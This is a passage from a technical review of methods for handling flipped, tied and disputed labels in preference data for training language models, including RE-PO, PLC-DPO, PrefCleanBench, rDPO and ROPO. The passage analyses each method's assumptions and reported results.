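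This is a practical concern with MultiPref, where annotators often prefer opposite responses. Cao and colleagues trained on the labels of its 227 annotators and found that most had reliabilities near 1, while some had much lower ones. They describe the annotators with low reliabilities as noisy, but people with minority tastes would get low reliabilities too. Compared with DPO, the method raised the win rate on AlpacaEval 2, an automatic benchmark, from 39.3% to 44.4% for Llama-3-8B and from 26.4% to 28.8% for Mistral-7B. Giving less weight to unusual tastes could also produce such gains if the benchmark's judge shares the majority's taste.

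The estimates also depend on the starting value, contrary to the theorem. On MultiPref, most annotators' estimated reliabilities ended up closer to 1 when they started closer to 1. The pairs in the main experiments, built from UltraFeedback prompts, had no annotator names, so Cao and colleagues treated all the labels as one person's work. RE-PO then estimates a single constant flip rate. With a starting reliability of 0.9, it raised Mistral-7B's length-adjusted win rate by seven points, from 28.5% with DPO to 35.5%. With 0.99, 0.75 or 0.55, the gain was between two and three points.

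Cao and colleagues got better results in a controlled test, where they took GPT-4o's labels as the truth and added random flips to copies of UltraFeedback to simulate one or two annotators. The estimated reliabilities closely followed the true ones, including when only one of the two annotators became less reliable. However, random flips don't reflect differences in taste, so this test can't show whether the method would confuse such differences with flipped labels.

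### Labelling the same pair three times

Repeated labels make it possible to identify flip rates without assuming how they vary with content. Liu and colleagues proved that three noisy labels per example are necessary and sufficient to identify that example's noise transition matrix, up to swapping the names of the classes. The three labels must have the same error rates, and their errors must be independent given the true label. The labels must also carry some information about the true label, and more than one true label must be possible.

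Two labels are too few to identify the error rates if the rates can differ by direction. In Liu and colleagues' example, suppose the true label is A with probability 0.7 and the error rate is 20% in both directions. This gives nearly the same distribution of label pairs as a probability of 0.8 with error rates of 24.2% when the true label is A and 7% when it is B, and slightly different values would match exactly. If a single flip rate ε covers both directions, two labels are enough, because the rate at which they match depends only on ε.

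The theorem requires all three labels to record the same hidden truth. This is reasonable for photographs of leopards and jaguars, because three people given the same photograph are labelling the same animal. But annotators of a preference pair each give their own judgement, and if people sincerely disagree, there is no single truth behind the three labels. Each label then favours A with probability q, independently of the others, so we can learn only q from different people's labels, however many we collect.

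The next table uses the pair with q = 0.7 again. It compares asking three people once each with recording one person's judgement three times. We assume that this person's view stays the same and that slips are independent.

| Explanation | Three people: all A / all B / mixed | One person three times: all A / all B / mixed |
|---|---|---|
| p = 0.7, ε = 0 | 34% / 3% / 63% | 70% / 30% / 0% |
| p = 0.9, ε = 0.25 | 34% / 3% / 63% | 38% / 6% / 56% |
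| p = 1, ε = 0.3 | 34% / 3% / 63% | 34% / 3% / 63% |

Labels from three different people give the same results under all three explanations. An estimator based on the theorem would give a 30% error rate each time, counting every sincere vote for B as a mistake. That rate is right only in the last row, where everybody agrees. Three labels from one person do distinguish the explanations, because they share one true answer, which is what that person prefers. So when people sincerely disagree, the theorem still applies only if the repeated labels come from the same annotator. Asking the same person again has its own weaknesses, such as misreadings that recur and views that change.

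The three-label theorem assumes that the probabilities of the different combinations of answers are known, and estimating them for one pair takes many sets of three answers, even with a steady annotator. If flips were equally likely in both directions and each person answered twice, 18% of people would give conflicting answers on a pair with a 10% flip rate, and 9.5% on a pair with a 5% flip rate. Telling these two rates apart on one pair would take about 80 people.

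A cheaper design would group pairs by a feature such as length and ask annotators to answer a few hundred pairs in each group a second time. The share of conflicting answers would show how the average flip rate changes with that feature, whatever the value of p for each pair. FA-DPO could learn its flip model from these repeated answers instead of inferring it from disagreements with the language model. This would supply what its first theorem takes as given.

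## Sorting pairs into correct, flipped and tied: PLC-DPO

Most of the methods so far treat a suspect label as either right or wrong, which leaves no place for ties. *PLC-DPO* (Cho, Ahn and Yun, August 2026) adds a third option. During training, it scores every pair as correct, flipped or tied, and accordingly reinforces the label, reverses it or pulls the margin towards zero. The method trains good models, and its flipped score detects random flips better than chance. Its tied score is weaker, probably in part because the method compares each margin with the average margin instead of zero.

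### From a margin to a correction

PLC-DPO starts from the DPO margin and standardises it:

z = (margin − running average) / running standard deviation.

The running figures follow the most recent batches of pairs. The method then computes three quantities for each pair and rescales them to add up to one:

- correct: w_c × e^(z/0.55)
- flipped: w_f × e^(−z/0.55)
- tied: w_t × e^(−|z|/1.15)

The numbers 0.55 and 1.15 are the settings from the main experiments. The constants w are initial weights. The paper does not give their values, so the table shows the scores that equal weights would give.

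| z | Correct | Flipped | Tied | Largest share of the loss open to correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.91 | 0.02 | 0.06 | 76% |
| 0.5 | 0.70 | 0.11 | 0.18 | 53% |
| 0 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0% |
| −0.5 | 0.11 | 0.70 | 0.18 | 53% |
| −1 | 0.02 | 0.91 | 0.06 | 76% |

The correct score multiplies the ordinary DPO loss, the flipped score multiplies the DPO loss with the label reversed, and the tied score multiplies log(1 + e^|margin|). This third loss equals the larger of the other two, so it pushes the margin towards zero from either side. The method treats the scores as fixed numbers when it updates the model, so training can't lower the loss just by changing them.

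Margins mean little at the start of training, so the first 7% of steps use ordinary DPO. The correction then grows to at most 85% of a pair's loss, and DPO supplies the rest. A confidence gate reduces the correction further by multiplying it by

((largest score − 1/3) / (2/3))^0.8.

The gate is 0 when the three scores are equal and 1 when one score is 1 and the other two are 0. Even a label with a flipped score of 1 keeps 15% of its weight in the recorded direction. Training therefore pushes p̂, the model's probability for the recorded label, towards 0.15, which is a softer correction than relabelling.

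The log-odds of flipped against correct fall linearly as the margin rises, as they do for the best possible detector. But standardising the margins changes which pairs look suspicious. Suppose the margins average 1 with a standard deviation of 1. A true tie with a margin of 0 then has z = −1 and looks flipped, while a pair with a margin of 1, where the model predicts that 73% of people would prefer the chosen response, looks tied. Standardising also magnifies small margins. In a dataset of only ties, about one pair in six would still fall more than one standard deviation below the average, unless the spread dropped below a fixed minimum.

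The gate also weakens the tied score. With equal initial weights, that score peaks at z = 0, where the gate switches the correction off, so the pairs that look most like ties would get plain DPO.

### Finding added flips

Cho, Ahn and Yun randomly flipped 20% of the labels in their training data and found that the flipped score identified these labels with an AUROC of 0.731. Delaying the correction until after 30% of training gave almost the same AUROC (0.734), so early mistakes probably weren't reinforcing themselves much.

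The flipped score averaged 0.473 on the added flips and 0.197 on the other labels. Per 1,000 pairs, the scores total about 95 on the 200 added flips and 158 on the other 800 labels. More of the total therefore falls on labels that nobody flipped, although some of those may have been wrong from the start.

A detector with an AUROC of 0.73 may still be a good one, since no detector could do better if p were 0.73 on every pair. But that AUROC limits what anyone can do with the scores. If the scores of flipped and unflipped labels follow normal distributions with equal spread, their averages are 0.87 standard deviations apart. The table shows what different cut-offs would then give for 1,000 pairs with 200 flips.

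| Share of good labels flagged | Good labels flagged | Flips caught | Share of flagged labels that are flips |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 8 | 14 (7%) | 64% |
| 5% | 40 | 44 (22%) | 52% |
| 10% | 80 | 68 (34%) | 46% |
| 20% | 160 | 102 (51%) | 39% |

With the 10% cut-off, reversing every flagged label would fix 68 flipped labels and spoil 80 correct ones. The problem gets worse when fewer labels are flipped. If only 5% were flipped, the same cut-off would catch 17 flipped labels and flag 95 correct ones. These figures are calculated from the assumed distributions, not measured in the experiment.

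An independent reward model contradicted 22.9% of UltraFeedback labels, and the flipped score also predicted which ones, with an AUROC of 0.779. The score and the reward model therefore flag many of the same labels, though these may include minority labels. The reward model comes from the same release as the judge behind most of the paper's win rates, so this check and those win rates aren't independent of each other.

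Another test gave much worse results. Here the researchers flipped the labels of "hard pairs", a term the paper doesn't define.

| Labels flipped | AUROC | Average flipped score, flipped labels | Average flipped score, other labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.29 | 0.07 | 0.28 |
| 10% | 0.37 | 0.18 | 0.35 |
| 20% | 0.49 | 0.40 | 0.42 |
| 30% | 0.59 | 0.55 | 0.43 |

At the two lower rates, the flipped labels looked less suspicious than the rest. Close calls alone would give an AUROC near 0.5, not 0.29. Possibly the model tended to contradict the original labels of the hard pairs, so reversing those labels made them agree with the model. The flipped score can't serve as an estimate of the flip rate, because it averaged 27% over all pairs when only 5% had flipped labels. It does rise as the researchers add more flips, as the paper emphasises. Cho, Ahn and Yun warn that the scores are not a "ground-truth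 audit" of the data. A high flipped score means only that the current margin favours a reversed update.

### Ties and divided opinions

Finding ties is easier if annotators can report them. Chen, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *On Extending Direct Preference Optimization to Accommodate Ties*, replaced the Bradley-Terry model in DPO with two older models that include ties. In one of them, published by Rao and Kupper in 1967, a judge declares a winner only if the difference is large enough to notice. If d is the reward of A minus the reward of B, the probabilities are

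P(A wins) = σ(d − k), P(B wins) = σ(−d − k), P(tie) = the remainder.

Chen and colleagues set k to log 3, about 1.1, which makes equally good responses tie half the time. Training on a pair labelled as a win raises the margin, and training on a pair labelled as a tie moves it towards zero.

In the translation experiments, each sentence was translated 32 times, and the two translations with the closest automatic quality scores were treated as a tie. Adding these pairs to the training data made ordinary DPO worse at translating, but did not harm the versions of DPO that labelled them as ties. Ordinary DPO's ideal margin on a tie is also zero, but recording the tie as a win pushes the margin away from zero.

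Public datasets often leave ties out, so PLC-DPO has to estimate which of the remaining pairs are nearly tied. MultiPref, which Miranda and colleagues (2025) introduced in *Hybrid Preference*, can be used to test these estimates. Each of its 10,461 pairs has labels from two crowdworkers and two experts with a graduate degree in the relevant subject. *ResponseRank* (2025), which excluded the longest texts, reports that about 26% of the individual labels are ties. The next table shows the tied scores that PLC-DPO gave to these pairs without training on them.

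| Annotators' labels | Pairs | Average tied score |
|---|---|---|
| Unanimous | 4,413 | 0.081 |
| Divergent | 4,774 | 0.090 |
| Mostly ties | 1,274 | 0.100 |

The averages are in the right order, and the differences are small but, with thousands of pairs, statistically clear. In another test, the researchers mixed UltraFeedback pairs with pairs whose two responses had exactly equal ratings. The average tied score was 0.094 on the equal pairs and 0.084 on the others, with an AUROC of 0.619. The flipped score separated the two groups better, with an AUROC of 0.659, as expected if a true tie has a below-average margin. Even so, the equal pairs had an average correct score of 0.711, so the method mostly treated their arbitrary labels as correct.

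Comparing margins with zero would not reliably identify pairs on which annotators disagree. In their study of diverging preferences, Zhang and colleagues tested whether small reward differences identify pairs with strong disagreement. For the ordinary reward models they tried, the AUROC was between 0.40 and 0.49, slightly worse than guessing. Reward differences were smaller when most annotators called a pair a tie. One large reward model averaged a difference of 7.3 on pairs where annotators agreed on a winner and 3.5 on agreed ties. A small margin can therefore indicate shared indifference, but it tends to miss pairs on which people strongly disagree.

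Zhang and colleagues did better with reward models that predict a range of opinions. One version gives each response an average reward and a variance, and learns both from all the annotators' votes. It identified pairs on which annotators disagreed with an AUROC of 0.62 on MultiPref and 0.58 on HelpSteer2. Another version, which predicts how many annotators will give each score from one to five, reached 0.65 on HelpSteer2. Developers could apply such models to datasets with one label per pair, but training the models requires some pairs with several votes.

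The same study is relevant to the earlier concern that methods such as RE-PO could raise their win rates by suppressing minority tastes. A language-model judge picked a winner on 74% of the MultiPref pairs that divided people, about as often as on pairs where people agreed on a winner (73%) and far more often than on pairs they agreed were ties (43%). The judge therefore usually rewards one response even where people are split.

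### Training results and ablations

Cho, Ahn and Yun compared models trained by PLC-DPO and other methods with models trained by DPO on the same data, using 57 combinations of dataset, model and benchmark. On average, PLC-DPO won 60.5% of comparisons against DPO, and the next-best method, which they call rDPO, won 55.5%. For rDPO, their description of the baselines cites a different method that controls for length, so their rDPO may not be the loss correction discussed earlier.

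PLC-DPO's advantage varied greatly between datasets. It won 74% of comparisons after training on Golden HH and 61% after training on UltraFeedback, but only 50% to 51% on Nectar and ORPO-mix. When the researchers flipped 30% of the labels in those last two datasets, its win rate rose to 72% and 70%. ROPO, the method from Liang and colleagues, reached 69% on both, so most of the gain doesn't depend on sorting pairs into three categories.

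To see which parts matter, the researchers removed them one at a time and averaged the win rates over four benchmarks.

| Version | Average win rate against DPO |
|---|---|
| Full method | 59.0% |
| No tied option | 57.6% |
| No standardising of margins | 57.5% |
| Lower weights for uncertain pairs, with no other correction | 53.4% |
| No flipped option | 51.6% |
| No warm-up or gate | 48.9% |

Reversing labels and delaying the correction produce most of the benefit. The effect of the tied option is too small to interpret. On one of the four benchmarks, which has only 80 prompts, the full method's win rate had a standard deviation of 7 points across three training runs of a larger model. The researchers also chose benchmarks where the full method showed the clearest pattern.

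PLC-DPO did handle ties in training well. When equal-rated pairs replaced 30% of UltraFeedback, PLC-DPO's lead over DPO grew from 8.3 to 18.5 points. The flipped score may explain much of this increase, because mixing a label with its reverse also keeps the margin near zero.

### Whether to train on hard pairs

If nobody can check the labels on hard pairs, a developer might drop them. Gao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Principled Data Selection for Alignment*, make the strongest case for dropping difficult pairs, but they define difficulty differently. They trained models on half the data and measured the DPO loss on the other half, repeating this until every pair had three held-out losses. A pair counts as difficult if its average loss is high, which usually means the models' ranking of the two responses contradicts its label. Ranking pairs by average loss is close to how confident learning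 looks for label errors.

Training only on the easier half of UltraFeedback raised Mistral-7B's win rate on the AlpacaEval 2 benchmark from 12.5% with DPO to 28.9%, and Llama-3-8B's from 15.5% to 25.3%. Gao and colleagues chose to keep half the data after seeing results on the same benchmark's prompts, so these gains may overstate the method's benefit.

They argue that most of the difficult pairs are beyond the model's ability rather than mislabelled. As evidence, they reversed the labels of the most difficult 40% of pairs in a smaller, cleaner dataset and saw no improvement. But if only a third of those labels were wrong, reversing them all would do harm, while dropping the pairs could still help. The examples they printed suggest a mixture. Pairs around the 60th percentile of difficulty had correct labels but required arithmetic or translation from Japanese to Filipino. Two of the three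 most difficult pairs were mislabelled. In one, the prompt asked whether a sentence about World Cup tickets followed from a text. The chosen response was a chatty reply about passports, and the rejected one was "Yes."

The better evidence that ability matters is that larger models benefited from more of the data. The best share to keep rose from 64% for a model with 3 billion parameters to 81% for one with 14 billion. But this could also be because larger models rank the labels more accurately and so put fewer good ones in the difficult group.

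Dropping difficult pairs can also remove useful training data. Mistral-7B scored 14.5% on a test of school mathematics after training on the easier half of the pairs, compared with 30.4% after DPO on all the data. Gao and colleagues attribute the drop partly to answers in the wrong format. Keeping 60% of the pairs instead of 50% raised the score to 28.6%.

In *Small-Margin Preferences Still Matter*, Pang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) argue against discarding difficult pairs, which they define as pairs whose two responses have similar quality ratings. That is closer to what "hard pair" means here. Their definition and Gao and colleagues' pick out largely different pairs, because Gao and colleagues had found that rating gaps barely predict which pairs have high loss. The two papers therefore disagree less than their titles suggest. Both groups found that DPO does worse when it trains on the pairs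 they call difficult.

Pang and colleagues use DPO on the clearer pairs, then train the model to imitate the chosen response in the others without lowering the probability of the rejected one. This makes sense for ties between two good answers, since imitating either does no harm. It is less suitable for pairs of bad answers, which Yeh and colleagues often found in the harmlessness part of HH.

The table shows results for Llama-3-8B trained on UltraFeedback. The AlpacaEval 2 figures include an adjustment for answer length.

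| Training method | AlpacaEval 2 | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|
| DPO on all pairs | 9.4% | 20.4% |
| Easier half only (Gao and colleagues' method) | 8.9% | 20.5% |
| DPO, then imitation on 7,387 close pairs | 14.4% | 16.6% |

Imitation improved results on one benchmark but worsened them on the other, and it worked only for the closest pairs. When Pang and colleagues used it on about half the dataset, the AlpacaEval 2 result fell to 3.8%, well below DPO's. They also did not reproduce the large gain from dropping difficult pairs once they adjusted for length. Without that adjustment, Gao and colleagues' method won 30.4% of comparisons on AlpacaEval 2, against 16.8% for DPO.

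Learning theory also suggests that clear preferences make rewards easier to learn. Luo, Ge and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Guarantee of Reward Modeling Using Deep Neural Networks*, study regret, the average true reward lost by choosing the response that a learned model ranks highest. They assume that few prompts have a close contest for the best response. More exactly, for any rival response, the share of prompts on which p is within t of one half is at most a constant times t^(α/(1−α)). A higher α, between 0 and 1, means fewer close contests. The regret is then at most a constant times

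(squared error of the learned rewards)^(1/(3−2α)).

With no limit on close contests (α = 0), cutting the squared error by a factor of 1,000 cuts this bound by a factor of 10. At α = 0.5 the bound falls by a factor of about 32, and as α approaches 1 it falls by nearly 1,000. The bound falls faster at higher α because a moderate error in the rewards doesn't change which response comes first when the best response is far ahead.

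The theory doesn't cover flipped labels, because it requires the chance of a contrary label to fall to zero as the reward difference grows. With random flips, that chance never falls below the flip rate. The theory also doesn't support dropping hard pairs. Close contests matter only when they are between the best response and its rivals. Removing prompts with such contests from the training data would improve the bound only for the prompts that remain, and users would still ask the removed ones.

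## Removing, reversing or correcting suspect labels: thirteen cleaning methods compared

Developers who suspect that some labels are wrong can remove those pairs, reverse their labels, or keep all the data and correct the loss. They can also do nothing, which makes sense if flipped labels do little harm.

### The cost of doing nothing

Shen, Sharma and Qin (2024), in *Towards Data-Centric RLHF*, randomly flipped labels in four datasets and trained reward models with 350 million to 7 billion parameters. They report that flips had no effect on accuracy until they reached 30% to 40% of the labels. That reading is generous, because at 30% flips the models reached between 79% and 95% of their peak accuracy, and guessing alone would achieve much of that. If a model's peak accuracy is 70%, guessing is right 50% of the time, which is 71% of the peak. The worst result (79%, for a 7-billion-parameter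 model on HH) would then be 55% accuracy.

Gao, Alon and Metzler (2024), in *Impact of Preference Noise on the Alignment Performance of Generative Language Models*, trained a small language model with DPO on summaries and dialogue, using a larger reward model both to supply the true preferences and to grade the results. They warn that 10 percentage points more noise can lower the win rate by 30 points, but the steep losses occurred only above 40% noise. Below 30%, another 10 points of noise lowered the win rate by less than 10 points. Even at 45% noise, the trained model beat its starting model more than half the time.

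Both studies found modest losses at low flip rates and steep losses as the flip rate approached one half. The earlier formula for close pairs predicts this, because a label with flip rate ε counts (1 − 2ε)² as much as a clean one.

| Flip rate | Clean labels that 1,000 noisy ones are worth |
|---|---|
| 10% | 640 |
| 20% | 360 |
| 30% | 160 |
| 40% | 40 |
| 45% | 10 |
| 50% | 0 |

PKU-SafeRLHF, a dataset about harmful requests, allows a rough check. Shen and colleagues found that each doubling of this dataset improved accuracy by 2.4% to 4.7%. Flipping 30% of the labels is like halving the data about 2.6 times, which should lower accuracy by 6% to 12%. The actual loss was 6% to 15% of peak accuracy.

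The two studies also measured different things. When flips shrink the preferences that DPO learns, the trained model stays closer to its starting point, which can lower its win rate without affecting its accuracy. Shen and colleagues observed this shrinkage when they added flips, as the predicted probabilities moved towards 0.5. On UltraFeedback, the models' calibration error fell from 0.183 to 0.086 at 30% flips. This drop doesn't show that the models improved, because a model that always predicts 0.5 has no calibration error.

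The probabilities moved towards 0.5 faster for HH than for UltraFeedback, which Shen and colleagues take as a sign that HH had more errors to begin with. But they found that the two responses in an HH pair tend to be much more alike, so the difference could be explained equally well by HH pairs being harder to judge.

More recent results for graded labels, which record how strongly the annotator prefers a response, fit the same pattern. In *Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026), a reward model averaged 0.843 on RewardBench with the original labels and 0.757 when half the labels were random. A random label still gives the correct preference about half the time, so this is roughly equivalent to flipping 25% of the labels.

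#### Regularisation and selection by confidence

Gao, Alon and Metzler also tried two remedies. Stronger regularisation, through a larger β or more dropout, didn't help and sometimes made the results worse. Keeping only pairs with a large true reward difference helped with only two of their three kinds of noise. One draws labels from the Bradley-Terry model, so it is sincere disagreement. The other adds random errors to the rewards before comparing them. Both produce most of their contrary labels on pairs with similar rewards. Dropping all pairs with a confidence below 0.8 removed over half the data and still improved the results.

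With random flips, the same selection didn't help. It chose pairs only by the size of the reward difference, not by whether the label agreed with the rewards, so the remaining pairs had the same flip rate as before. A filter that compared each label with those rewards would have found every flip. The experiment therefore shows that removing close pairs doesn't help if their labels are no worse than the rest, but it doesn't show that filtering in general fails against random flips.

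### Thirteen ways to clean a dataset

*Clean First, Align Later* (Yeh and Li, 2025) introduced PrefCleanBench, a benchmark that compares 13 cleaning methods on HH, UltraFeedback, PKU-SafeRLHF and HelpSteer2. Five ways of flagging pairs each come in two versions, one that removes the flagged pairs and one that reverses their labels. The other three methods only remove pairs.

| Method | Pairs it flags | Treatment |
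|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o judge | GPT-4o gives the rejected response a higher score | Remove or reverse |
| Reward gap | Lowest average margin among eight models trained on the same dataset | Remove or reverse |
| Unanimous committee | All six outside reward models prefer the rejected response | Remove or reverse |
| Majority committee | At least four of the six prefer the rejected response | Remove or reverse |
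| Difficulty gap | Smallest difference between the two responses in how much the prompt helps to predict them | Remove or reverse |
| Difficulty | The prompt doesn't help to predict the chosen response, or helps too much | Remove |
| Prompt complexity | All but the 6,000 prompts with the most topic tags | Remove |
| Prompt diversity | All but 6,000 prompts that cover many different tags | Remove |

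The last three methods don't look for wrong labels. Yeh and Li define low-quality data to include poor prompts and poor responses as well as unreliable labels.

After cleaning, Llama3-8B was first trained to imitate the chosen responses and then trained with DPO. Cleaning therefore affects both stages, and reversing a label also changes which response the model learns to imitate.

The comparison used two measures. The first is the average reward that an outside reward model gives to answers from the model trained on cleaned data. The second is the win-tie rate, the share of 200 test prompts on which GPT-4o scores that model's answer at least as high as the answer from a model trained on the original data. Because ties count in favour of the cleaned data, a rate above 0.5 doesn't show an improvement. Two equally good models that tie on 30% of prompts would have a rate of 0.65, and with 200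 prompts the sampling error is about seven percentage points either way. Removing pairs by reward gap on UltraFeedback gave a win-tie rate of 0.68 even though the average reward fell.

### Removal against reversal

The table shows average rewards for the five methods that come in both versions. Rewards aren't comparable between datasets.

| Method and treatment | HH | UltraFeedback | PKU-SafeRLHF | HelpSteer2 |
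|---|---|---|---|---|
| No cleaning | 6.00 | 4.11 | 6.32 | 6.51 |
| GPT-4o judge, remove | 6.11 | 4.19 | 6.93 | 5.66 |
| GPT-4o judge, reverse | 5.77 | 3.99 | 5.75 | 5.30 |
| Reward gap, remove | 6.33 | 3.89 | 6.48 | 6.53 |
| Reward gap, reverse | 5.25 | 4.11 | 6.13 | 5.21 |
| Unanimous committee, remove | 6.28 | 4.05 | 3.27 | 5.21 |
| Unanimous committee, reverse | 6.84 | 4.02 | 3.20 | 5.37 |
| Majority committee, remove | 7.29 | 4.25 | 8.48 | 6.83 |
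| Majority committee, reverse | 7.01 | 4.03 | 3.18 | 5.46 |
| Difficulty gap, remove | 5.82 | 3.99 | 7.11 | 6.75 |
| Difficulty gap, reverse | 5.33 | 4.07 | 5.23 | 5.50 |

Removal did better than reversal in 16 of the 20 comparisons. It improved on the original data in 13 cases, while reversal did so in three. Removing the pairs whose labels the majority of the committee contradicted gave the highest average reward on all four datasets.

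In 11 of the 20 comparisons, removing the flagged pairs worked better than keeping the original data, and reversing their labels worked worse. Wrong labels alone don't easily explain this. Removal should help only if more than half of the flagged labels are wrong, and in that case reversal should help more. Either the flagged pairs do harm whichever way they are labeled, or training on less data helps.

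Yeh and Li give evidence for the first explanation. They read 50 HelpSteer2 pairs that the majority committee had flagged and 50 that it had kept. The kept pairs tended to have clear instructions or specific questions. Many flagged pairs had poor prompts, such as a greeting with no request, a vague question, or a request for a list of product descriptions with no information about the products. The responses to these prompts were usually generic or made up. Some flagged pairs had correct labels, which reversal would make wrong. When both responses are bad, neither label is much use, and the first stage of training teaches the model to imitate a bad response either way.

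If bad pairs are the main problem, filtering should help most on datasets with many harmful requests. The results for other language models fit this. Removal by majority committee raised the average reward on HH and PKU-SafeRLHF for all five models that Yeh and Li tried, but on the other two datasets it raised the reward in only five of the ten combinations of model and dataset.

They also offer a reason why the committee did better than GPT-4o. They argue that when both responses are harmful, GPT-4o must still choose one and so keeps about half of the pairs, whereas the committee's votes are mixed and more likely to lead to removal. But if six models vote at random, at least four of them go against the label only 34% of the time, so the committee would remove fewer of these pairs than GPT-4o. It would remove more only if its members leaned towards the rejected response.

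#### Training on less data

The second explanation is harder to rule out because the benchmark doesn't include random removal as a comparison. Keeping only 6,000 prompts leaves about 4% of HH's 160,800 training pairs, and because the model makes a single pass through the data, training time falls by the same proportion. Selecting the prompts by complexity still raised the average reward on HH from 6.00 to 6.72 and gave the highest win-tie rate of any method on that dataset, 0.76. Selecting by diversity raised the reward to 6.77. Either the selected prompts were unusually good, or a full pass through HH is more training than the model needs.

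Results for different shares of removed data don't settle the matter. The next table shows average rewards for removal by reward gap.

| Dataset | None removed | 10% | 20% | 30% | 40% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HH | 6.00 | 6.14 | 5.93 | 6.33 | 6.06 |
| UltraFeedback | 4.11 | 3.99 | 3.89 | 3.84 | 3.73 |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | 6.32 | 6.00 | 6.48 | 5.88 | 5.87 |
| HelpSteer2 | 6.51 | 5.66 | 6.53 | 6.40 | 6.54 |

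The table does not support Yeh and Li's conclusion that removing 20% to 30% of the data works best, which they say matches the known amount of noise in HH. On UltraFeedback, the more they removed, the worse the model did. On HelpSteer2, removing 10% lowered the reward by 0.85, but removing another 10% brought it back up, which looks more like variation between training runs than an effect of label quality. The "known" noise rate is the share of labels that don't match reward model scores, which includes minority labels.

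Random variation may affect the main results too. On PKU-SafeRLHF, removing only the pairs that all six models contradicted cut the average reward to 3.27. The majority rule removes those pairs and others, and it raised the reward to 8.48. Two other reward models also gave low scores to the model trained after the smaller removal, so the drop isn't specific to one reward model. But it is hard to see why removing the most suspicious labels would do so much damage when also removing less suspicious ones helps. The benchmark doesn't report how much results vary between training runs, so the large gap between removal (8.48) and reversal (3.18) on this dataset is weaker evidence than it looks.

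#### Reward models as filters and graders

The committee adds outside information because its members were trained on other preference data. The main grader isn't on the committee, but it is also a reward model, and reward models may share biases. One of the two additional graders comes from the same developer as a committee member. Filtering with reward models could therefore train a language model to give answers that reward models score highly, without making those answers better for people.

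However, using the same judge to clean the data and score the trained model doesn't guarantee a good score. GPT-4o measured the win-tie rate, yet the model trained on HH after GPT-4o removed suspect labels had a rate of only 0.49. Yeh and Li also compared GPT-4o's verdicts with human verdicts on 50 HH prompts and reported strong agreement.

Yeh and Li acknowledge that, without true labels, they can't measure what share of unreliable pairs each cleaning method catches or how many good pairs it flags. They also warn that cleaning may remove minority views. They suggest building a benchmark in which people have checked some of the labels.

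### Filtering against loss correction

Yeh and Li also trained Llama3-8B with seven alternatives to DPO, including rDPO, which corrects the loss for an assumed flip rate. In this table of average rewards, "filtered" means that the majority committee removed suspect labels.

| Dataset | DPO | DPO, filtered | rDPO | rDPO, filtered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HH | 6.00 | 7.29 | 4.24 | 5.39 |
| UltraFeedback | 4.11 | 4.25 | 3.66 | 3.79 |
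| PKU-SafeRLHF | 6.32 | 8.48 | 4.90 | 6.04 |
| HelpSteer2 | 6.51 | 6.83 | 5.81 | 6.16 |

Filtering helped both DPO and rDPO, while correcting the loss lowered the reward on every dataset. Even with filtering, rDPO did worse than DPO on the original data. Filtering also raised the average reward in 30 of the 32 combinations of training method and dataset.

This is strong evidence that the committee's filter is useful, but not that correction is a bad idea. The filter used the judgements of six reward models, whereas rDPO used only a single assumed rate of flipped labels. The benchmark's table of training settings doesn't list that rate, which may have been too high. The settings may also suit DPO best, since all seven alternatives scored lower than DPO on HH without filtering. Chowdhury and colleagues had tuned the assumed rate and found that rDPO did better than DPO on the same dataset.

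### Combining a robust loss with filtering

ROPO, the method from Liang and colleagues, adds filtering to its mostly sigmoid loss. Training alternates between updating the model and removing the 20% of pairs with the highest loss. To avoid losing the removed prompts, the method generates three new responses to each. It pairs them with the two original responses, labels the original as better in each pair, and adds the new pair with the lowest loss to the training data.

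The sigmoid loss can improve detection only by producing a better model. Both it and DPO's loss fall steadily as the margin rises, so they rank the pairs in the same order for any given model. Liang and colleagues argue that the sigmoid loss separates flipped labels from correct ones better. They prove that, with 30% flips and p = 0.6, a DPO model's probabilities must be within four percentage points of their ideal values for the loss to be higher on a flipped label than on a correct one. For the sigmoid loss, they only need to be within 50 points. But the ideal probability for the better response is 0.54 under DPO and 1 under the sigmoid loss, so both conditions amount to the model giving that response a probability above one half.

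It seemed to do so in practice. For summaries of Reddit posts, 60% of the pairs in the top fifth by ROPO loss had flipped labels, compared with about 34% of those in the top fifth by DPO loss. If 20% of all labels were flipped, removing the top fifth would catch 60% of the flips with ROPO and about 34% with DPO.

The table compares win rates without added flips and with 40% of the labels flipped at random. Alpaca Comparison is another set of pairs labelled by a language model. Win rates are measured against an older OpenAI model for models trained on Alpaca Comparison or UltraFeedback, and against the dataset's chosen summaries for models trained on the Reddit summaries.

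| Model and dataset | DPO, none | rDPO, none | ROPO, none | DPO, 40% | rDPO, 40% | ROPO, 40% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B, UltraFeedback | 90.6% | 87.0% | 91.1% | 82.7% | 83.2% | 87.7% |
| Mistral-7B, Alpaca Comparison | 69.8% | 68.5% | 75.4% | 65.8% | 66.3% | 74.0% |
| Mistral-7B, Reddit summaries | 63.0% | 62.4% | 79.0% | 49.6% | 52.6% | 75.8% |
| Llama-2-7B, UltraFeedback | 60.5% | 57.8% | 68.9% | 54.0% | 55.9% | 66.7% |
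| Llama-2-7B, Alpaca Comparison | 51.1% | 49.8% | 55.9% | 44.7% | 49.9% | 54.5% |
| Llama-2-7B, Reddit summaries | 56.8% | 54.8% | 78.8% | 35.2% | 46.0% | 79.2% |

The comparison between DPO and rDPO helps explain the PrefCleanBench results. Without added flips, rDPO was behind DPO in all six rows. With 40% flips, it was ahead in all six, although some differences are tiny. Liang and colleagues tried several assumed flip rates and kept the best, but all the rates were above zero, so rDPO probably overcorrected when the labels were mostly right. PrefCleanBench added no flips, and its rDPO results resemble the left half of this table.

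ROPO outperformed the other methods in every case. Much of its lead was present even without added flips, including a 16-point lead for Mistral-7B on the summaries. Liang and colleagues see this as evidence that the datasets already contain many errors. But ROPO also trains on new pairs that the other methods don't use. To measure the effect of each part of ROPO, the researchers added the parts one at a time for Mistral-7B on UltraFeedback.

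| Version | No added flips | 20% flips | 40% flips |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 90.6% | 86.2% | 82.7% |
| Robust loss | 89.2% | 87.6% | 86.3% |
| Robust loss and filtering | 89.4% | 88.2% | 88.1% |
| Robust loss, filtering and new responses | 91.1% | 88.6% | 87.7% |

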